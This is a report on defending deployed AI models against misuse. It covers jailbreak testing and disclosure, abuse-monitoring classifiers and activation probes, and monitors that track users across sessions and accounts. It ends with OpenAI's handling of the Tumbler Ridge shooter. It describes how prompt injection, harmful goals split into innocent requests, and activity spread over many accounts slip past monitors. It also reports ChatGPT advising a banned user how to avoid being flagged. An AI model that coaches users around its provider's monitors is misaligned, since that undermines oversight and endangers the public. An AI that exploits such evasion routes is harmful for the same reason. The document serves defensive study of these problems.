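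This method makes providers state assumptions that a count of testers' hours leaves out. Several of those assumptions are doubtful. Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and they leave open how to handle harms that take only a few days. Their simulation also assumes that publishing a jailbreak doesn't change the number of attempts, but the surge in Grok images after Musk's posts suggests that it can. In the example above, a published jailbreak that removed the 60-day delay would raise expected successes from 0.1 to 0.5 a year. If it also doubled the number of attempts, expected successes would reach 1 a year.

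The novice is also a narrow case, because the state hackers and criminal groups in Anthropic's threat reports have more skill and probably more money. Even for the novice, FAR.AI's lower bound of $14,000 for the best-defended models is less than half the assumed budget of $30,000, so the result does not establish that a novice would give up.

### How far a test result carries

All of this depends on testers finding roughly what attackers would find. Because of the search effect, a few hundred testers may miss a weakness that the public later finds. When *n* independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Testers found no universal jailbreak of the production classifiers in 198,000 attempts, so the rate could be as high as about one in 66,000. At that rate, about three of the 200,000 attempts in the earlier example of a public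 service would succeed.

Testers also stop sooner than attackers. Anthropic's private programme paid for an answer once it reached half the normal detail, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that better incentives might have produced stronger attacks. Someone who wants a working weapon has a reason to continue past that point, and attackers keep trying after a bounty programme closes.

Other differences favour the provider. Sharma and colleagues described the system's structure to their testers and told them which answers had passed, information most attackers would not have. Paid testers are also more skilled, so each of their attempts is a stronger test. It isn't clear whether these differences outweigh those that favour attackers, and the answer is probably different for a casual user than for an organised group.

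A provider learns little about the next weakness from fixing the last one. The 99% figure for Fable 5 concerns one technique that Anthropic already knew about. Testers in Anthropic's bounty programme had found no universal jailbreaks for the two-stage classifiers, but experts outside the programme did, although Cunningham and colleagues add that this took substantial effort and automated tools. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once someone has built such a tool, the hours that human testers needed are a poor guide to how much effort the next attack will take.

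A provider learns more from repeated tests than from a single one. If skilled people keep looking, and each new weakness takes longer to find and is less useful to an attacker, the provider has some reason to think the easily found weaknesses are gone. This requires many people to keep looking and report what they find.

### Outside testers and the safe harbour

Independent researchers take a risk when they test safeguards, because providers' usage policies forbid getting around them. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposes that providers voluntarily commit to a legal safe harbour, which would protect researchers who test in good faith from being sued, and a technical one, which would protect them from losing their accounts. The technical protection may matter more in practice, since providers have seldom gone to court over their terms. The proposal would also make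 research less dependent on the companies' own programmes, in which the provider chooses the testers.

Providers have accepted parts of this idea. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. To report jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, a researcher must first be admitted to a bounty programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even weaknesses the company has already fixed, and neither company's agreement clearly lets a researcher warn another provider whose model has the same flaw.

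Google, Meta and Grok's developer exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google argues that jailbreaks need long-term work across several disciplines and directs people to the feedback buttons in its products. Those buttons provide no way to describe a jailbreak method and no guarantee of a reply. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed Grok's developer about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated response.

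Secrecy has a purpose, because anyone can use a jailbreak that is published before it is fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this but would limit the secrecy to a fixed period, as is customary for software flaws, and then let researchers describe their work in general terms. They also object that providers grade reports themselves, often by unpublished criteria, even though admitting a serious jailbreak would embarrass them. For example, Anthropic was judging its own product when it responded to people who claimed in June to have defeated Fable 5's safeguards. It said, as Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek, that some of the outputs had not come from the model and that the rest contained only general information already in public sources, and it may well be right.

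Anthropic's newer programme for reporting jailbreaks in Fable 5 comes closer to what the critics want, though it covers only jailbreaks for hacking and pays nothing. Anyone can submit a report without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected providers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to pressure from the government's intervention, since Anthropic's programme for weapons jailbreaks remains closed.

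They propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports all year, grade them by one standard, alert every affected provider and publish how long fixes take. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers, so he has a professional stake in how such a system works. The proposal is based on the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled software flaws this way since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and four other universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to the same centre, though providers don't have to take part.

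## How abuse monitoring detects misuse

A provider has to search its records of user activity to catch attackers because they, unlike red-teamers, keep the weaknesses they find to themselves. Abuse monitoring begins with an automatic score for each message and, in a small share of cases, ends with a person reading the conversation.

### From a score to a human reviewer

Microsoft uses classifiers on the Azure service that offers OpenAI's models to businesses. They check both the customer's prompts and the model's answers for four categories of harm, including hate, sexual content and violence, and assign a severity level to any harmful material. Anthropic runs several classifiers at once, each a version of Claude prompted or trained to detect a particular kind of violation.

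A provider can block an exchange immediately if the classifiers score it high, and may only log it if the score is lower. Because blocking interrupts the user, the provider needs to be surer before it blocks than before it logs. Microsoft also passes the classifiers' results to a separate system that looks for patterns, so a message that got past the filter can still count as part of a pattern later.

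Google Cloud logs more for some models than for others. For most of Google's own models, it may log a customer's prompts after a classifier detects suspicious activity. For outside models it labels "Advanced AI", which include Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and OpenAI's GPT Astra, it logs every prompt and response, and both Google and the developer run automated tools on the logs. If logging starts only after a classifier detects something suspicious, nobody can check the customer's earlier prompts, which seemed harmless at the time.

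The next step is to combine the scores across an account's history. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless conversations, and an ordinary user has 100 conversations a month. About one such user in 20 gets at least one false flag, but only about one in 50,000 gets three or more. Someone who has ten harmful conversations, each with a 50% chance of a flag, has about a 95% chance of getting three or more. Requiring three flags before acting therefore spares nearly all ordinary users and still finds most persistent abusers.

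That calculation assumes that false flags are independent, but they often aren't. A novelist who writes about poisonings will set off the same classifier for the same harmless reason every week, so a longer history makes the novelist look more suspicious.

Microsoft's pattern score takes account of how often harmful content appears, how severe it is, how urgent the trend is, and whether the behaviour looks intentional. Repeated jailbreak attempts count as a sign of intent. Such scores can also rank cases for review, and the ranking should reflect both the probability and the size of the harm. A case with a 1% chance of leading to $1 million of damage should be reviewed before one that is 90% likely to be a $500 fraud, because its expected loss is $10,000 rather than $450.

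Another AI model usually does the first review. According to Microsoft's October 2025 account of its data handling, the company may select a sample of a suspicious customer's prompts and answers for automated review. An employee may step in when the automated result is too uncertain or automated review isn't available. The employee needs a manager's approval, works on a secured computer, and retrieves individual requests by their identifiers. For models running in the European Economic Area, those employees are located there too. Some customers have permission to opt out of human review, and Microsoft warns that detection may then be less accurate.

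Reviewers read text without knowing much about the person who wrote it. A request to break into a server looks the same whether or not the server's owner has agreed to a test. Both companies may therefore contact the customer, who can supply evidence missing from the logs, such as a contract for the test.

Reviewers' decisions also show where the classifiers went wrong, but privacy promises limit how providers can use those decisions. Google does not allow training on the prompts it logs, and Microsoft does not use customers' text to improve its content filter without consent. Providers presumably have to correct the classifiers in other ways, such as with new rules, different thresholds or artificial examples.

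A more basic problem is that when no classifier flags a kind of misuse, nothing prompts a correction. A provider could look for such misuse by reviewing a random sample of conversations. Microsoft's reviewers can't do this, because they may open only material that the system has flagged or linked to a suspicious pattern. This restriction protects customers' privacy, but it means the company has to rely on other sources to learn what its classifiers miss.

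### Four kinds of monitoring

| Kind | What it covers | Main cost | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | The written request and answer | Running a second model | Harm that looks ordinary in writing |
| Probe | The main model's internal activity | Training a new probe for each model | Unfamiliar kinds of input |
| Monitor with memory | Several conversations, or several accounts | Storing and comparing records | Activity it can't link together |
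| Investigator-led search | Logs and outside information | Skilled people's time | Cases that produce no lead |

A text classifier uses much the same material as a human reviewer. It is independent of the main model, so a provider can update it without changing anything else. But it may be expensive. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, point out that checking every exchange with an equally capable second model could double the cost of the service.

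Probes avoid most of this computation because they reuse numbers that the main model has already produced. A language model produces thousands of these numbers, called activations, for each token it processes, and uses them to compute what to write next. The simplest probe multiplies each activation by a weight learned from labelled examples and adds up the results.

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested probes on requests for help with hacking. Their best probes were about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro used as text classifiers, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. Google has since deployed such probes in Gemini.

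The probes had trouble with inputs unlike their training examples, especially long ones. If 50 harmful tokens appear in a document of 50,000, a probe that averages over the whole document gives them 0.1% of the weight. Kramár and colleagues got better results when the probe used its highest scores instead of the average. But their improvements helped little against attackers who adapt to the monitor.

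*Language Model Security Modules* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) compares text classifiers, which check a model's answers, with probes, which monitor its activations. A text classifier can judge a passage only after the model has written it, whereas a probe can react before the user receives the next token. However, a probe can detect only behaviour that shows up in the activations, while a text classifier can draw on knowledge the main model lacks. In a test on a small open-weight model, a set of probe-based rules cut the success rate of harmful requests from 39.4% to 3.3%, but raised wrongful refusals of harmless requests from 0.8% to 3.1%.

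Servers process many users' requests together, so they can attach a score to the wrong request, which makes even an accurate score useless. When Zhang and colleagues left out the steps that keep each score with its request, the server released 878 answers that it would otherwise have refused under the same rules.

Providers can also combine a probe with a text classifier. Kramár and colleagues relied on the probe when its score was very high or very low, and sent the uncertain cases, about 8%, to a language model. The combination made fewer errors than either part alone, although the margins of error were wide. In the two-stage system that Cunningham and colleagues tested at Anthropic, about 10% of traffic went to the second, larger classifier. The first stage can raise many false alarms because its flags only trigger a second check. It used about a third as much computation per check as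 the larger classifier, but still accounted for about 77% of the system's computation because it ran on every exchange. This helps explain the later switch to a probe.

### The Iris Cyber Probe

In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Reflection AI tested a probe that works without a language model backing it up. Their Iris Cyber Probe takes its input from the company's own model, Beam, and has only about 350,000 adjustable numbers. It carries information forward from one token to the next, so each score reflects the earlier messages in a conversation as well as the current one.

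The researchers collected conversations in which AI agents carried out tasks, some of them harmful. A language model split each conversation into segments, each a single request, action or explanation, and labelled them harmful or harmless. It left a segment unlabelled if its answers about that segment didn't agree. The researchers trained the probe on about 52,000 conversations and tested it on 6,282 new ones, which contained about 25,000 harmful and 92,000 harmless segments.

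For comparison, three general-purpose language models judged the same segments based on their text. The researchers used a separate group of conversations to set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of the harmless ones. At this main setting, Kimi K3 caught the most harmful segments of the three models. The researchers then repeated the test with a limit of 1%.

| Result on new conversations | Iris probe | Kimi K3 |
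|---|---|---|
| Harmful segments caught, 5% setting | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmful conversations caught, 5% setting | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless conversations flagged, 5% setting | 5.44% | 5.85% |
| Harmful segments caught, 1% setting | 65.0% | 27.7% |
| Harmful conversations caught, 1% setting | 80.2% | 64.9% |

The probe leads by 20 points on segments but by almost nothing on whole conversations, because a monitor can miss several harmful segments and still catch the conversation with a single flag. The lead therefore matters most to a provider that wants to stop an agent mid-task. A provider that only wants to send the right accounts to a reviewer would gain little from the probe at the 5% setting, but considerably more at the 1% setting.

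The probe also had an advantage in the comparison, because it was trained on conversations from the same sources as the test conversations, labelled by the same procedure, while Kimi K3 was given only a written policy. On a separate set of single requests, at the 1% setting, the probe caught 67.6% of the harmful requests and wrongly flagged 2% of the harmless ones, while Kimi K3 caught 57.6% and wrongly flagged 0.13%. Alfano and colleagues conclude that the text classifiers did better on isolated requests when false alarms had to be rare.

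False alarms were less common in everyday work than in the main test, which included many difficult harmless cases. The probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions at the 5% setting. Kimi K3 flagged 0.03%, although it judged whole sessions instead of monitoring them continuously.

The probe added little computing overhead, but somewhat more than the headline figure of 0.6% suggests. That figure is the drop in throughput, the amount of text the system produced per second, with 64 simultaneous users. To achieve it, the researchers added a fifth graphics processor to the four that ran Beam, so the output per processor fell by about a fifth. When the probe shared the original four, throughput fell by 4.8%, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

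### When the alarm comes

A late alarm can't undo some harms, such as an agent sending stolen data to a criminal. The Iris probe raised its first alarm during the first harmful segment in 56% of the harmful conversations, after it in 28%, and before it in 10%. It raised no alarm in the other 6%.

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), of the University of Oxford, focused mainly on timing in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*. They assembled about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work and tested 17 monitor configurations on them. In some transcripts, the user splits a harmful goal into requests that look innocent individually. In others, a malicious instruction hidden in outside material, such as an email, takes over the agent, an attack known as prompt injection. The rest are harmless or show the agent refusing to comply.

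For each harmful transcript, the researchers marked a harm window, which opens when the agent first commits to doing something harmful and closes when it carries out the overall goal. In one example, the agent commits to sending a fake login email at message 25, collects the passwords that come back, and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls within the harm window.

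The monitors did very well on the usual measure, AUC, which is the chance that a monitor gives a randomly chosen harmful transcript a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On the split-up tasks, a monitor that read the whole conversation and judged the combined intent of the requests had an AUC of 0.96. It caught 96% of the harmful transcripts while flagging no more than 10% of the harmless ones, but its first flag fell inside the window in only 17% of the harmful transcripts.

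AUC doesn't show this because it uses one overall score per transcript, regardless of where the suspicion arose. A flag on the opening message counts as much as one at the moment the agent sends the fake email. The best configuration for timing, which first picked out suspicious passages and then scored them, placed its first flag in the window 50% of the time. That figure is optimistic because the researchers chose the threshold using the test transcripts. When they fixed the thresholds in advance, the timing scores on these tasks fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

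Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early, often on preparatory steps or on the user's message just before the agent acted. An early flag may cut off someone who has done nothing wrong if it ends the conversation, but it is welcome if it only sends the case to a reviewer. Many providers would also want to catch a harmful request before their agent starts on it, so the low scores partly reflect the decision to count harm as starting when the agent acts.

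Refusals raise the same issue. On most of the models tested, the monitors that judged the agent's actions flagged between 28% and 48% of transcripts in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. Pramod and colleagues count those flags as errors because no harm followed. An investigator might disagree, because a refused request can still be informative. ChatGPT refused to help a user with the campaign against Sanae Takaichi, but the request revealed a good deal to OpenAI.

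The benchmark also shows that some monitors detect only certain kinds of misuse. The monitor that judged the combined intent of the requests was no better than guessing on prompt injection, with an AUC of 0.52. Its AUC rose to 0.99 when it judged the agent's actions instead.

The transcripts are artificial, and a single AI model wrote all the agents' messages. AI models also labelled the message where the harm began on the split-up tasks. When a second model labelled 40 of the transcripts, its labels matched exactly in 67.5% of them, so the start of the window is uncertain.

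### Why most alarms are false

About 45% of the conversations in the Iris test were harmful. In real traffic the share is tiny, and this changes what an alarm means. Precision is the share of alarms that are true:

*Precision = true alarms ÷ (true alarms + false alarms)*

Suppose that 1,000 of 100 million conversations are harmful and that a monitor catches 93% of them, or 930. If it also flags 5% of the harmless conversations, it raises about 5 million false alarms, and about one alarm in 5,400 is true. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.05% leaves 50,000 false alarms. Suppose a second stage then checks every alarm, keeping 95% of the true ones and 1% of the false ones. The last column is based on a reviewer spending five minutes on each alarm.

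| Monitor | True alarms | False alarms | Precision | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% false positive rate | 930 | 5,000,000 | 0.02% | 417,000 hours |
| 0.05% false positive rate | 930 | 50,000 | 1.8% | 4,200 hours |
| 0.05%, then a second stage | 884 | 500 | 64% | 115 hours |

The second stage makes human review practical, but it misses 46 more cases. It would not have done the same for the first monitor, because keeping 1% of 5 million false alarms would still leave 50,000, and precision would be only 1.7%.

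These numbers assume that the monitor catches just as many harmful conversations after the provider makes it a hundred times stricter, which the Iris results show is too optimistic. Going from the 5% setting to the 1% setting reduced the share of harmful conversations caught from 94.1% to 80.2%, and the share of segments from 93.1% to 65.0%. If the stricter monitor caught only half the harmful conversations, precision after the second stage would still be a workable 49%, but the system would miss 525 of the 1,000 harmful conversations.

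The calculation also assumes that the two stages make independent mistakes. In practice, a harmless conversation that the first stage wrongly flags is likely to be a difficult one, such as a professional testing a client's network, and the second stage may wrongly flag it for the same reason. If the second stage kept 20% of the false alarms instead of 1%, 10,000 would remain, and precision would fall from 64% to 8%. Stages that use different evidence should share fewer mistakes, which is a reason to pair a probe with a text classifier, or either one with an account's history.

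Precision also depends on how common the misuse is. With 10,000 harmful conversations instead of 1,000, the same two stages would reach about 95% precision. A provider therefore can't expect the precision measured in a laboratory test, where harmful examples are plentiful, to hold for its own traffic.

### Misuse in many small pieces

A person can also spread misuse across several conversations, so that no single one contains enough evidence for a monitor to recognise it. For example, they might ask separately for a login page, a polite email about a password and a way to send it. Each request is ordinary, and only someone who sees all three together has reason to suspect a scam. The main model usually can't connect the requests because it starts each conversation afresh.

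Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, measured how much a monitor gains from keeping its own record of each user across sessions. Experts first listed the components of each known kind of attack. After every session, a language model identified which components the user had obtained and added them to the user's record. The system flagged the user once the record contained a large enough share of any list.

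On 336 test cases, a monitor that judged each session by itself caught only 44.6% of the attacks, with a precision of 96.2%. Magnet caught 75.0%, with a precision of about 95%, and a monitor that kept only the most suspicious messages caught 72.0%. The test set had roughly as many attacks as harmless cases, so precision would be much lower in real traffic, where attacks are rarer. Magnet can recognise only attacks that the experts have already described.

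Magnet follows one account, so it can't help when someone uses several. In the earlier example, a person with ten harmful conversations had a 95% chance of getting three flags. If those conversations are spread evenly over five accounts, each account has only two, so none can reach three flags. Isak and Dressman suggest linking accounts through things that are harder to change than a username, such as payment methods, devices and network addresses. These links can wrongly connect unrelated people, since a whole university may share a network address, and can miss accounts that belong to the same person, since criminals use stolen cards.

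Another approach is to look for similar content. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a test in which agents divided hacking tasks among many accounts. At modest false positive rates, an ordinary monitor caught essentially all the attacks within one conversation but only about 20% of those spread out.

Their own monitor groups each new conversation with similar ones from other users. When a group contains enough suspicious material, a language model reads its most suspicious conversations together. This caused almost no delay for about 99% of traffic. The researchers counted an attack as caught if the monitor blocked any one of its requests. When harmless conversations outnumbered harmful ones ten to one, the new monitor caught between 81% and 87% of attacks, compared with 75% for an ordinary monitor with a similar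 false positive rate. At a hundred to one, the new monitor caught 66% and the ordinary one 55%.

The advantage remains, but both monitors get worse as harmless traffic grows, and real traffic could easily contain 100,000 harmless conversations for each harmful one. The false positive rate in the larger test was 1.47%, which would mean about 1.5 million false alarms in 100 million conversations. Six testers spent two months attacking the system and found ways to make it miss related conversations or raise too many false alarms, and the researchers changed the design in response. The testers' jailbreak attempts were easier to catch than expected because the testers reused variations of the same attempt across accounts.

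The connections are harder to find in API traffic, because the provider may be unable to tell a customer's end users apart. Microsoft offers API customers a tool that identifies potentially abusive end users, but it relies on the user information that customers send with their requests.

No technique of this kind works across providers. If someone gets one component from ChatGPT, another from Gemini and a third from an open-weight model on their own computer, no company has the complete record.

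### Searches led by investigators

Investigators can sometimes make these connections because they aren't limited to one company's logs. Anthropic's leads come from its detection tools, enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources. Anthropic has also hired outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and leaked credentials.

A lead from outside narrows the search for misuse. A classifier has to find 1,000 harmful conversations among 100 million. An investigator who has learned which email addresses a criminal group uses may have only 50 accounts to check. If ten of them belong to the group, that is one in five before any software has scored a message. The investigator can also compare writing habits, working hours and targets, and can spend days on a case that a classifier must judge in a fraction of a second.

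This work is slow and needs an initial lead, so it works better against organised groups than against thousands of unconnected fraudsters. It also tends to come too late to prevent the first harm. But it can reveal misuse that looks legitimate from inside the service. The ShinyHunters affiliates sent their requests through a real customer's account. Investigators could have discovered that kind of access by finding a leaked key for sale on a criminal forum, even if every request had looked like ordinary business.

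## Bans, repeat offenders and reports to the police

After reviewers or investigators confirm misuse, the provider usually warns or bans the user. In a few cases, it must also decide whether to tell the police. In June 2025, OpenAI banned a Canadian teenager but did not tell the police, and eight months later she carried out a school shooting.

### The provider's options

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles possible violence. A trained reviewer reads a flagged conversation and considers the user's earlier behaviour. The reviewer can dismiss the case, treat it as a violation or pass it on for a deeper investigation that uses structured criteria to assess the risk. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

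| Measure | What it can stop | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Careless or mistaken violations | A determined abuser learns what to hide |
| Limits on speed or features | Bulk work, such as mass-produced spam | Slow, low-volume misuse continues |
| Ban | Further use of that account | The person opens another or goes elsewhere |
| Preserving evidence | Loss of records before the police ask for them | The provider has already deleted them, or nobody asks |
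| Telling other companies | The same person's misuse of other services | The other company can't match the tip to an account |
| Telling the police | Harm outside the service | Officers lack grounds to act, or confront a harmless person |

Bans can cost the provider money, which gives it a reason to prefer warnings. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that customers who broke Anthropic's rules brought in an estimated 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The estimate covers rule-breaking in general, so much of that money may have come from people who posed no danger.

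Closing an account also stops the provider from seeing what the person is doing. Investigators who suspect a network may want to watch it for a few days and find the other accounts before closing any, but people can come to harm while the investigators wait.

Evidence can disappear quickly where a service deletes its logs after 30 or 55 days. An American agency can ask a provider to preserve a user's data for 90 days, but Anthropic points out that the request alone doesn't oblige the company to hand anything over. OpenAI (2026) discloses user data to governments only under valid legal process, or when it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury.

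### Tumbler Ridge: the decision in June 2025

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and a teacher at the local secondary school, wounded about 25 other people and killed herself. Later that month, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned an account of hers in June 2025 without referring her to the police.

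OpenAI's vice president of global policy explained how the company had handled the account in a February 26 letter to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). According to the letter, an automated system detected the account, and human reviewers then considered whether it broke the usage policy and whether to refer it to the police. OpenAI closed the account but did not refer it because it found no "credible and imminent planning" in what it could see at the time.

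The user had described scenarios of gun violence over several days, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal. About a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police before management decided against it. Some employees thought the messages pointed to real violence and urged the company to report her, according to Giansante's *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada’s AI Accountability Gap*.

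### What came out after the shooting

O'Leary disclosed that Van Rootselaar had used a second account. OpenAI's system for spotting banned users who open new accounts missed it. The company found the account only after her name became public, and then passed it to the police. She had opened it on the same device as the first, according to court documents described in NPR's *How ChatGPT helped Canadian school shooter plan an attack and avoid detection* (2026). A shared device is one of the more obvious links between two accounts.

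O'Leary also described more flexible criteria for referrals, which OpenAI had refined with experts in mental health, behaviour and policing. The company now accepts that violence may be imminent even if the user never mentions the target, means and timing. She wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account under these criteria if it discovered the account today. She also wrote that the work with the experts had taken place several months earlier, so it probably began before the shooting. A provider that lowers its threshold can also review accounts it has already banned, but O'Leary mentioned no such review.

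In September, the journalist Mark Follman published the first public account of the conversations in the American magazine Mother Jones. He did not disclose his sources in the article, according to The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026). He had read "significant portions" of the chat history, according to Vennavally-Rao's *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (2026).

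According to Follman, OpenAI closed Van Rootselaar's first account because she sought advice about mass-killing scenarios set at a famous real mall. On her second account, ChatGPT explained why OpenAI had flagged the first and suggested how to avoid being flagged again. It refused some requests, but she got around the refusals by repeating or rewording them. Her last exchanges, on the day of the attack, were about the timing of school shootings.

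Follman asked OpenAI whether its systems ever flagged the second account, and the company declined to answer. If the systems never flagged it, the classifiers or their thresholds failed. If they did flag it, either nobody reviewed the conversations or a reviewer left the account open.

The Verge's *Tumbler Ridge families are suing OpenAI* (2026) reported that seven families had sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for negligence. They alleged that the company had kept quiet to protect its reputation and its planned share offering. Altman apologised to the town in April. British Columbia sued in California in September, and its attorney general said OpenAI had refused to give the province the chat history (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, 2026). The police, who have their own legal powers, said that every company they had asked for data had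 complied.

By December, people who were present at the shooting had filed more than 30 complaints, which one federal judge in San Francisco will hear together. The plaintiffs allege that Van Rootselaar asked ChatGPT more than 100 questions about explosives and modifying her weapons between June 2025 and the attack. In an amended complaint filed on December 8, they also say she had played out the school attack in dozens of exchanges, according to CBS News' *How ChatGPT helped fuel the Tumbler Ridge shooter's violent fantasies*. The plaintiffs chose which passages to quote, and no court has ruled on them. OpenAI has asked the judge to dismiss the case, citing users' "right to receive information and ideas" under the First Amendment.

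Much of this was not in front of the employees who debated the case in June 2025.

| Fact | When OpenAI could have seen it | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Several days of gun-violence scenarios | June 2025 | February 2026 |
| Scenarios set at a real mall | June 2025, if Mother Jones is right | September 2026 |
| The second account | After the June ban, but OpenAI linked it to her only after the shooting | February 2026 |
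| What she wrote on the second account | Between the ban and the shooting | September and December 2026 |
| Police visits to her home and temporary removal of guns | Not in its own logs, as far as anyone has reported | After the shooting |

Based on the first account alone, OpenAI's decision was defensible under its rule at the time, since none of the reporting mentions a date for an attack. But a real location would make the case for a referral stronger than O'Leary suggested in the letter, and some of OpenAI's own staff drew the opposite conclusion from the same messages.

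Nobody knows whether a referral would have prevented the shooting. The police had visited the home several times over mental-health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. The plaintiffs argue that officers who knew this history might have recognised the danger in a report from OpenAI. But the police had already acted on their own concerns, and the attack still happened.

PBS's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* reports that Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June after two separate shootings. The alleged gunmen had reportedly asked ChatGPT questions while planning their crimes. OpenAI replied that its models had repeatedly encouraged them to seek real-world support.

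### Where to set the threshold for a referral

A high threshold for reporting users to the police misses attackers, because few people describe a complete plan to a chatbot, while a low one sends the police to people who were writing fiction, venting or ill. Suppose, using invented numbers, reviewers read 100,000 accounts with violent content in a year and 20 of those users will go on to attack someone.

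| | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| People referred to the police | 200 | 20,000 |
| Future attackers among them | 5 | 16 |
| Future attackers missed | 15 | 4 |
| Harmless people referred | 195 | 19,984 |
| Precision | 2.5% | 0.08% |

Using the low threshold would lead to reports on 11 more attackers and 19,789 more harmless people, or about 1,800 for each extra attacker. If the police prevented half the attacks they heard about, the change would stop five or six a year. About ten people would also be hurt if one extra police visit in 2,000 led to an injury. Whether the change does more good than harm depends on how many people each attack would have killed and how the police behave during visits.

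Many critics worry about that second risk. When OpenAI disclosed that it might report users to the police, readers quoted by Futurism objected that heavily armed officers, who often lack training in calming people down, can make a mental-health crisis worse. Futurism also asked how OpenAI would protect against swatters, people who make false threats in someone else's name so that the police raid that person's home. A low reporting threshold makes swatting easier because the impostor needs to write less to trigger a report.

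But a provider holds only part of the evidence, and the police may hold the rest. Suppose that, judging from an account alone, the chance of an attack is one in 1,000, which is too low to justify a visit. If officers find that they once removed guns from the same home, and this multiplies the odds by 50, the chance rises to about one in 20. The police could check their records first and visit only if they found something. They would then never visit most of the harmless people, although they would still have their names and some of their private conversations.

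Reporting a user to the police only works if the provider can identify the user. An unverified name and a rough location may not be enough, and a mistaken match would put an innocent person under suspicion.

Providers can also alert people other than the police. OpenAI may notify parents whose accounts are linked to their teenager's when it detects possible signs that the teenager is in acute distress. In April 2026, it said it would soon let adults name a trusted contact, whom it could notify when the user might need support. Such a contact can help someone who is ill without involving armed officers, but a relative may be the intended victim, as two of Van Rootselaar's relatives were.

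Giansante objects to companies choosing the threshold at all. Banks must report transactions linked to money laundering, and health professionals must report patients they believe pose a serious threat, but no comparable law covers AI companies. She argues that companies that set their own thresholds, and face no penalty for getting them wrong, will tend to do nothing. The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits may have changed that incentive, since a company that fails to report a user could have to pay damages. They could also lead companies to report too many users, because someone the police wrongly visit is less likely to bring a case on that scale.

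Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said in September that Parliament would address AI safety that autumn (Karadeglija, 2026, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*).

### Published figures on reports

Outsiders can't check how well OpenAI's new criteria work. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page doesn't show how many people the company has reported to the police over possible violence, or what the police found. It does count emergency requests, in which a government asks the company for data. OpenAI received 28 in the first half of 2026. In the previous six months, it received 10 and disclosed data in response to one. These figures cover cases where the authorities already had a concern, so they are little help in judging OpenAI's own referrals.

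Reports of child sexual abuse material are far more common, partly because American law requires providers to report any they become aware of. OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearinghouse for such material, in the first half of 2026. Anthropic (2026) reported 5,005 pieces of content in the second half of 2025, up from 613 in the first half. By then, it was using classifiers as well as software that recognises known images, so better detection may explain much of the rise.

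The large number of child-safety reports doesn't mean that companies could report future attackers as reliably, because in a case like Tumbler Ridge the reviewer has to predict what a person will do rather than judge what an image shows.

### Coming back after a ban

OpenAI tries to close a banned user's other accounts as well and to stop new ones. How much this achieves depends on how quickly the provider finds each account and how long the person needs to replace it:

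*Share of time active = days before each ban ÷ (days before each ban + days to get a new account)*

If a provider takes 30 days to ban someone who needs one day to return with a new account, that person is active 97% of the time. Banning them after three days lowers the share to 75%. If replacing an account also took ten days instead of one, the share would fall to 23%. Fast detection therefore achieves little if anyone can open a new account in a minute, as do identity checks if a new account lasts for months.

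The formula assumes that an offender has one account at a time. The fake-news operator in Bangladesh had 29, so closing one would have removed about 3% of them. When an operator has many accounts, it makes sense to identify the linked accounts first and then close them together.

Stolen keys let a banned person return under a real customer's name, as the ShinyHunters affiliates did for about three weeks. Many keys are available to steal. According to Anthropic, one suspected affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and automatically searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code. Banning the account attached to a stolen key punishes the customer it was stolen from. The provider can instead cancel the key and tell the customer, but the thief may have others.

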